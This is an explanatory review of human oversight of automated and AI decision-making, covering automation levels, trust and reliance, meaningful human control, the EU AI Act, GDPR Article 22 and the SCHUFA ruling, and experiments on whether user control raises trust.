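# Human Oversight of AI Decisions and User Trust

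## What do oversight, control and trust mean when an AI system decides?

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement that lets a person monitor, approve, change, stop or reverse what the system decides or does. Public bodies and companies use such arrangements when software sorts benefit claims, scores loan applicants, suggests diagnoses or carries out whole tasks on someone's computer. The European Union's AI Act and the data protection rules that bind the EU's own institutions both provide for human intervention in automated decisions. People usually hope that a person will catch the system's mistakes and that everyone concerned can then trust it. Researchers were studying both error detection and trust long before modern AI, in cockpits, on ships and in factories, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

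Suppose a clinic uses a triage tool, software that reads a description of a patient's symptoms and puts the patient in one of three queues (see today, see this week, manage at home). The nurse who types in the symptoms is the *user*, the person who works with the system and receives its advice. The doctor who checks the tool's decisions and can move a patient to another queue is the *reviewer*. A patient with chest pain whom the tool sends home is the *affected person*. This patient is the one harmed if the decision is wrong, but usually has no control over the tool and may not know that the clinic uses it.

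One person can hold two of these positions. If the clinic has no doctor to spare, the nurse is both user and reviewer. Babylon Health supplied a symptom checker to a British health service, and patients consulted it themselves, so the user was also the affected person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and reports that the British care regulator raised concerns in 2018 that the tool had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

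People who use an AI system, supervise it or are affected by its decisions need different protections. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks that users get training and a plain-language account of the system's reasoning. It also asks that staff who supervise the system have enough time and the authority to halt it without fear of reprisal, and that affected people have a way to appeal. A clinic could protect the nurse who uses the system and the doctor who supervises it, but still give the patient no way to appeal.

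### Ways of keeping control

People can exercise control before a decision, while the system is running, or afterwards. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. The table shows how the clinic might use the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | At the clinic | What becomes of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision (*in the loop*) | No patient joins a queue until the doctor agrees | The doctor can stop it before it reaches the patient |
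| Changing the result | The tool proposes a queue and the nurse can pick another | The nurse can correct it, after noticing it |
| Watching and stepping in (*on the loop*) | The tool fills the queues by itself while the doctor watches a screen | The doctor can stop it, but only by noticing in time |
| Setting rules in advance | The clinic bars the tool from sending home anyone with chest pain | The rule prevents the mistakes its writers foresaw |
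| Reviewing each decision afterwards | The doctor reads through last week's cases | The clinic can call the patient back, perhaps too late |
| Reviewing samples or totals afterwards | The clinic checks one case in ten, or counts how many patients the tool sent home | A pattern may come to light; most single mistakes will not |

The loop terms became common in the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines a human as *in* the loop if a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, *on* the loop if the robot can do both under an operator who can override it, and *out of* the loop if no human acts at all. The terms carry over to triage or lending easily enough, but they describe only a person's place in the process. A doctor who approves four hundred queue assignments an hour counts as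 in the loop, even though she has an average of nine seconds for each.

A single deployment can pass through several of these arrangements. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne creams and gels. A physician checks every prescription in advance until the pilot has served 100 patients, HealthDay reported in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The system then prescribes by itself for another 400 patients, and a physician reviews those prescriptions each week. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, so doctors may never see up to 90% of them. The company also sends Utah's AI office monthly reports with patient numbers and any outcomes it has observed, according to the local broadcaster KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence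 prescribe acne treatments*.

The makeup of a sample matters as well as its size. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and adds that the sample should include different kinds of outcome. In the clinic, if the doctor samples only the patients whom the tool marked as urgent, the doctor can find false alarms but not missed heart attacks.

### From ten levels of automation to five user roles

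Ranking these arrangements by how much the machine does goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which examined how a person could direct a remote underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms with a computer doing part of the work. Their scale of automation has ten levels, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) lists in a later wording. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the person, either every time (level 7), on request (level 8) or only when its program selects the case for reporting (level 9). At level 10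 it acts and ignores the person.

Level 5 is now called "in the loop", and level 6 is one version of "on the loop". The scale has long been used, but a single number describes most systems only crudely. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed considering four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The triage tool, for example, might do all the analysis and leave the choice of queue to the nurse.

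In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes a more basic objection, that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He puts automation and control on separate axes and urges designers to aim for high levels of both. A triage tool could sort every patient automatically and still give the staff rules they can edit, a queue they can see and a stop button that works. His approach seems right about what designers can offer, but it doesn't settle whether busy staff will use those controls well.

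The ranking has returned in another form for *AI agents*, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, files or payments. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels and names each after the role left to the user. It uses the same agent and the same request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, at every level and varies only the user's role.

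An *operator* plans the work and asks the agent for help. The agent may suggest search queries, summarise a document when the user clicks a button or complete a line of code, but it carries out nothing until the user agrees. A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, they divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. A *consultant* lets the agent run the project and gives preferences and direction when asked. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or a sign-off on a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

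The roles of consultant and approver are similar, since the agent asks the user questions in both. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with the format of a finished report. The agent might ask a consultant what the report most needs to do, whereas it shows an approver a format it has already picked, a casual document in bullet points, and waits for a yes or a no. Such a request to approve one action before the agent carries it out is a *permission prompt*. Feng and colleagues warn that users may lose interest and approve these prompts without reading them, and that an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about.

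They also insist that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. An agent that can only do sums, but runs in the background all day without supervision, has a lot. (A warning about words: the EDPS uses "operator" for someone who supervises a system, which is closer to a reviewer than to Feng and colleagues' hands-on user.)

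### Trust and reliance

A person in any of these roles may or may not trust the system. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as accepting the tool's queue or letting the software carry on. Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean a belief, a willingness to act or even the act itself. Lee and See drew on social psychology to put these in a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow.

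Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust of a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone may also distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. For example, a nurse with forty people in the waiting room might follow the triage tool all afternoon without believing in it.

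Two studies of "trust" may have measured different things, because a questionnaire measures attitude and a count of accepted suggestions measures behaviour. Some researchers call the behaviour "demonstrated trust".

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard names for two ways reliance can go wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it skew their decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

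Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 1,000 patients at the clinic are having a heart attack, and that the tool raises an alarm for 9 of them and for 10% of the other 990, which is 99 people. The nurse then gets 108 alarms, of which 9 are real. The tool catches 90% of heart attacks, but 11 of every 12 alarms are false, and a nurse who learns to ignore them is responding to how often they are wrong.

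For single pieces of advice, recent studies use the terms *over-reliance* (accepting the system's output when it is wrong) and *under-reliance* (rejecting it when it is right). *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even against other available evidence, makes over-reliance more likely. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice but accept the same or worse advice from a person, makes under-reliance more likely.

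Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that trust can be more or less specific. A nurse who trusts the triage tool on sprained ankles and doubts it on chest pain may be better calibrated than one who trusts it moderately on everything. A rise in trust is therefore an improvement only if trust was too low to begin with.

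### Feeling in control and having control

*Perceived control* is how much control a person feels they have. *Effective control* is how much they can change outcomes for the better. A person can have the formal authority to intervene without having either. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories to determine how much support each would get. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. These conditions limited advisers' effective control and might well have made them feel powerless.

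The opposite mismatch occurs when people feel there is control but little exists. Each prescription in the Utah pilot carries a clinician's name, according to HealthDay, although no person writes the prescription. A patient who sees the name could easily assume that a doctor made the decision.

The words "for the better" in the definition also matter, because the EDPS calls oversight "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that standard, a doctor who overrides the triage tool ten times a day and is wrong each time does not have effective control, despite having a good deal of power.

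### Does oversight increase trust?

These terms let us split the question that most people ask about oversight into separate questions. Suppose the clinic's nurse has always been free to ignore the triage tool, and the clinic now adds a weekly review by a doctor. Before the change, the tool picks the right queue for 80 out of 100 patients and the wrong one for 20. The nurse accepts 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, and finds the correct queue for the 12 patients whose wrong answers the nurse rejects. That puts 84 patients in the right queue.

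After the change, the nurse feels reassured that somebody is checking and gives the tool a higher score on a trust questionnaire. The nurse now accepts 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, so reliance has risen from 80 acceptances to 96. Only 80 patients are now first placed in the right queue, the same number as if the tool had been used without a nurse.

Oversight increased trust in the sense that the nurse feels better about the system and uses it more. But it did not help the nurse judge when to trust the system, because the nurse now accepts nearly all of its mistakes. The figures are invented, and a different nurse might become more careful on learning that a doctor will look. Still, the example shows that people can like a system more and use it more without trusting it where they should, so a study has to measure all three separately.

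The second question hardly applies to the patient, who never sees the tool's advice and so can neither accept nor reject it. The remaining questions are whether the patient feels better about the clinic's decision and whether that feeling is justified.

Researchers have often measured trust with questionnaires and drawn conclusions about whether people rely on AI systems appropriately. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that directly tested whether people accept an AI system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. Of 729 search results from 2018 onwards, 22 papers met their criteria, and 20 of those studied novices rather than people experienced in the field or with AI. They conclude that scores on trust questionnaires do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

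## When does a person have real control over an automated decision?

An organisation can easily prove that a person signed each of its automated decisions, but proving that the person had effective control is much harder. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed tests for whether the person had such control, and European law contains rough versions of some of them.

To compare the tests, suppose a benefits office uses software that scores each claim for the risk of overpayment and recommends stopping payment when the score is high. A caseworker sees the file and the score, then confirms or overrules the recommendation. She has 200 files to review at two minutes each, and her manager expects her to agree with the software at least 95% of the time. If the software is wrong about 20 of the 200, she could overrule only 10 without missing her target, even if she spotted all 20. One of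 the 20 concerns a cleaner whose employer paid three months of late wages at once, which the software counted as a rise in income.

### Tracking and tracing

The term *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36, and adds that the term still has no universally accepted definition.

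In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to give a philosophical account of such control. They first argue that being in the loop is not enough for control. A person whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but has neither the information nor the options to influence much. Someone with more influence may still misjudge what the system can do.

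Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees good reason to go out and help someone in the street, but can't, lacks this control because the process behind their behavior doesn't respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the software and the people around it as one such process, and derive two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

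*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. We can check this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It labelled new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Because it was tracking snow, it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

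*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when the crash happens, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. The condition is also meant to prevent harm, since someone who knows the system's limits and their own responsibility has the means and the motive to act before anything goes wrong.

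The decision about the cleaner fails the tracking test if the relevant reason is that people on low incomes should keep their benefits. The payment would also have stopped if the deposit had been a real pay rise instead of late wages, because the score depends on the size of the deposit, not on what it was for. The caseworker could tell the two cases apart by reading the payslips, but she will rarely manage that in two minutes.

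Tracing probably fails as well. The developers know the score handles irregular pay badly, but they assume a caseworker makes the decision. The caseworker knows her name is on the decision, but nobody has told her about the problem with irregular pay. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use and commanders who feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both halves of the condition, which creates what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*.

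However, the office could pass both tests without giving the caseworker any more time. If the head of the office has read the error figures and accepts responsibility for them, the decisions trace back to a person. If the head also considers some wrongly stopped payments acceptable for the sake of speed, the system arguably tracks the head's reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept implications of this kind. They argue that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has control of it and is culpable for that reason. They regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

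They also leave open whose reasons the system should track, which could be those of operators, designers or legislators. The head of the office and a welfare charity could therefore agree on the test and on every fact about the software, but still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control. The tests are more useful for finding out who is answerable for a system than for finding out whether a particular reviewer can do the job.

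### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) addresses that second question. It argues that the purpose of oversight is mainly to reduce risk, and identifies four things a person needs in order to reduce it reliably.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's input by default. The caseworker's overrule button works, so she has causal power over the cleaner's file. Her target makes the button unattractive to use, but by their definition it is still a real option. She would lose causal power if a supervisor automatically reinstated the software's recommendation every time she went over her target of ten.

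*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what might go wrong and which action would prevent it. The caseworker fails this condition because she doesn't know that the software mishandles late wages and has no time to find out from the file. Seeing the score first makes this worse, because people who have seen a number tend to notice the evidence that fits it.

*Self-control* is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. The caseworker may well have enough self-control at file 10 but too little by file 190.

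*Fitting intentions* means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Conflicting roles can get in the way. In one of their examples, a personnel manager must check a hiring system for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only remedy for the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The agreement target puts the caseworker in a similar position. She may start the day intending to protect claimants, but once she has overruled the software ten times, each further correction counts against her, so this condition is likely to fail too.

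Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so they sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This has an uncomfortable consequence for the benefits office. If the caseworker had no way of knowing that the wages were late, she is not morally responsible for stopping the cleaner's money, even though hers is the only signature on the decision. (Legal responsibility is a separate matter, as they point out.)

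Sterz and colleagues deliberately use vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" in their definitions, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. This makes the conditions more useful for identifying a bad arrangement than for certifying a good one. They still show that each problem needs its own remedy. Doubling the caseworker's time to four minutes would improve her knowledge but leave the target in place. Abolishing the target would free her to act on what little she knows.

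### What the AI Act will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes several of these conditions law for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, and systems public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act lists five things the person assigned to oversight must be able to do. The table pairs them with the conditions Sterz and colleagues think they reflect, and adds how the caseworker would fare.

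| What the reviewer must be able to do | Matching condition | The caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | No. Nobody has told her about irregular pay |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control | Perhaps, after training, though awareness gives her no extra time |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Only if she knows what a given score means |
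| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Causal power and self-control | Yes for any one file, though the target discourages it |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Causal power and self-control | Only if the office gives her a way to halt the scoring |

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system need not meet every one of them in full. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time to read a file, but the Act sets no minimum time per case and does not mention agreement targets.

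Sterz and colleagues find that fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the text, which regulates what people do and largely omits their motives. They also criticise the list as a loose collection that singles out automation bias from many relevant biases and covers the system's output but not its input. In the cleaner's case, the problem began with the input, a deposit that the software misclassified.

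Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them. For systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for credit, employment and benefits, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the amendment, gives 2 August 2028 as the date by which all the main milestones will have passed.

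### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Until then, the main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the decision.

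The weakness of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a university that uses AI to recommend which students to admit. If an employee makes the final decision, Article 22 does not cover the recommendation. An organisation could therefore avoid the rule by hiring someone to click "confirm". European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and rules out "a token gesture". The British regulator also advises that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human merely rubber-stamps it.

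The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. A lender turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA had provided negative information, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

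The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan to applicants with a poor score. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave applicants without protection, because the lender would usually lack the information needed to explain the decision and the scoring company would have no duty to provide it to them. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

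After SCHUFA, a human signature at the end of the process is no longer enough to show that a person controlled the decision, because a court can examine how far the score determined the result. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it concerned a score that one company supplied to another. A benefits office that calculates its own scores might therefore face the more familiar question of whether its caseworker's involvement is merely token. Under either approach, a written target for caseworkers to agree with the score 95% of the time would weaken the office's case.

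### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Under regulators' guidance, constant agreement with the software is a warning sign that a decision is really automated. Ben Green of the University of Michigan expects little benefit if an office responds by telling its caseworkers to overrule the software more often, because in most of the studies he reviews, people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases.

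Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions, which they mostly cannot do. Governments typically adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. He considers this harder than making the predictions, and doubts that training can give staff the ability to do it.

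Green's other objection is that oversight requirements make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of being arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to put before a judge at all.

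Oversight also shifts blame down to the people using the system. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but their superiors chose to buy and deploy the system. In the benefits office, the manager who set the two-minute limit could likewise blame the caseworker for the cleaner's lost income.

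The two objections are independent. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is empirical, and the evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff were able to override many of a screening tool's errors. The claim about legitimacy and blame would hold even if reviewers were excellent. Green argues that good reviewers would make an unjust system harder to criticise, because its defenders could point to the errors the reviewers had caught.

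Green would keep human oversight but add *institutional oversight*, which requires an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it for a high-stakes decision. The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software becomes. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests.

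If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm do most of the decision-making. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only to the extent that research shows it improves their decisions.

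An agency that plans to combine people and software must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with ordinary volunteers because those studies are quick and cheap, then with the practitioners who will use the tool. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another. Before the benefits office stopped anyone's payments on the basis of a two-minute review, it would have to find out whether caseworkers can catch errors in that time.

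Finally, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body must approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council decides after discussing the department's report at a public meeting.

### Keeping the duty and checking the reviewers

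Laux agrees with much of this diagnosis but still wants the law to require oversight. He is more cautious about the evidence. People sometimes defer to algorithms too much and sometimes too little, and he doubts that anyone can say how reliable reviewers are across every kind of AI system. He takes from Green the idea that institutions should expect their reviewers to fail and plan for it. The stakes are higher because people tend to trust a system more if they hear that a human is involved, and that trust is misplaced if the human has no effect.

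The idea comes from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections, divide powers and let citizens sue the state because their founders did not trust officials to behave well unsupervised. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argues that this built-in distrust allows citizens to trust their institutions. Laux applies the same thinking to the people who oversee AI.

He distinguishes people whose judgment helps produce a decision from people who can only correct it afterwards. At Meta, for example, content moderators help decide whether a post comes down, and an Oversight Board can later reverse the decision. The caseworker is in the first group, and an auditor or appeal body is in the second. Either kind of reviewer may fail because they lack competence or have bad incentives, and the caseworker has both problems.

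Laux proposes six principles. One, *justification*, adopts Green's requirement for a written case backed by tests of whether the reviewers are effective. Laux warns that such tests work well where everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, such as an injury, and less well for questions of fairness. *Transparency* would require the office to publish how its oversight works and how well it performs, and to disclose any AI that the reviewers themselves use. *Justiciability and accountability* would let the cleaner appeal, and might make a negligent reviewer liable for damages.

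The other three principles spread power. *Periodical mandates* rotate outside auditors so that they don't go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. *Limited competence of institutions* keeps any one oversight body from monopolising decisions. *Collective decisions* put several people on a case, as a jury does, so that one careless or corrupt member has less influence. For example, the AI Act's rules for remote biometric identification require at least two people to confirm a match. Laux comments that two people are almost always too few to gain anything from pooling their judgment, and that improving judgment would require a third.

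He acknowledges that auditors who rotate lose experience with the systems they audit, and that groups can amplify their members' errors. He expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence. But these predictions come from political theory, and he reports no trial of the principles on AI reviewers.

There are reasons to keep the legal duty besides accuracy. Laux sees oversight as essentially a way for people to keep control of the technology, so evidence that reviewers perform badly is a reason to improve their work, not to remove them. The duty also gives affected people a right they can enforce. If the cleaner can show that the software in effect made the decision, they can use Article 22 to require a person to look at the payslips. Green objects that such rights put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't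 afford to use it. That seems a good argument for adding checks that nobody has to request, such as having a second caseworker re-examine a sample of stopped payments without seeing the score, but a weak argument for dropping the right.

Laux's checks on reviewers do little to address one of Green's objections. A second caseworker, a rotating auditor and a working appeal might restore the cleaner's benefit within a week, but none of them would decide whether the office should be scoring claimants at all. That decision comes earlier, when the office writes its justification, and under Green's proposal an elected body could then refuse permission.

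## Which kinds of control do users value, and do they raise trust?

Lawmakers can require that somebody be able to overrule an AI system, but the people who work with it may not want that power or trust the system more once they have it. Researchers use surveys to ask users what they want, and experiments to test whether people use a system more often when they can influence it and how they rate it afterwards. Influence usually makes people more willing to use a system, but its effect on rated trust is much less consistent.

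### What workers say they want

Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers from 104 occupations about AI systems that could carry out tasks for them (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). Together, the workers rated 844 computer tasks, such as using a borrower's accounts to judge how risky a loan would be, with each person rating only familiar tasks from their own occupation. They first talked about their work in a short recorded interview, and considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether automation threatened their job.

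Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do all of it, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for welcoming automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. Some workers in these fields wanted help with the tedious parts of the job but not with the creative work.

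Another question placed each task on what Shao and colleagues call the Human Agency Scale:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent handles the task alone |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input |
| H3 | Agent and human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

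H3 was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations, and H5 was the most common only among editors. Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement the same tasks required with current technology. Workers picked a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter.

The question asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively, so their answers partly reflect what they think AI can do. Shao and colleagues treat these answers as the levels workers desire, but a proofreader who thinks AI misses errors might answer H4 even though they would prefer H1. The scale also measures involvement, which doesn't always give workers control.

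The interviews help explain why workers want to stay involved. When asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable, and 23% feared that it would replace them. One worker imagined using AI as a research assistant but planned to review every answer because they did not trust its accuracy. Giving such workers more control could well make them more willing to use AI without increasing their trust in it.

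### Letting people change a forecast

The best-known experiments on this question come from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They had already found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have seen that its mistakes are smaller than those humans make. People tended to believe that algorithms weigh information more consistently, but that humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. Perhaps, then, people disliked being stuck with a forecast they suspected was wrong, and would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers.

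In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real American high school students had done on a standardised maths test. They predicted percentiles, so a student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of test takers. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants learned that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn $5 if their own average error was within 5 percentiles, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles, so anyone whose average error exceeded 25 earned nothing.

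Most participants then chose, once for all 20 students, whether to use the model's forecasts or rely on their own without seeing the model's. In one group, those who chose the model had to accept every forecast unchanged. In another, they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and in a third, they could replace 10 of the 20 with any number they liked. A fourth group made no such choice. They saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as freely as they wished.

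Only 32% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change it, but about three-quarters did when they were allowed either kind of change. Dietvorst and colleagues then ran two similar experiments online, one with a new task and one with tighter limits on changes.

| Task | What people who chose the model could do | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Students' test results (laboratory) | Change nothing | 32% |
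| | Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| | Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Ranking US states by airline passengers (online, 1,040 people) | Change nothing | 47% |
| | Move each forecast by up to 5 ranks | 75% |
| | Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 77% |
| Students' test results (online, 816 people) | Change nothing | 47% |
| | Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
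| | Move each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The small differences between people who could move a forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles were not significant. The published version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* concludes that people want some control over the outcome but not greater control. People didn't use all the freedom they had. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the forecast by 5.0 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved it by 1.3.

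In both experiments with students' test results, the groups with an adjustable model also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used the model. In the airline task, letting people replace ten forecasts outright led as many of them to use the model as the five-rank limit did, but this group's forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who could change nothing. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore favour limiting the size of each change.

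In these three experiments, the chance to make changes increased reliance on the model, raising the share of people who chose it by 21 to 44 percentage points. Participants also rated their confidence in the model's forecasts on a five-point scale, but Dietvorst and colleagues report no interesting differences between the groups.

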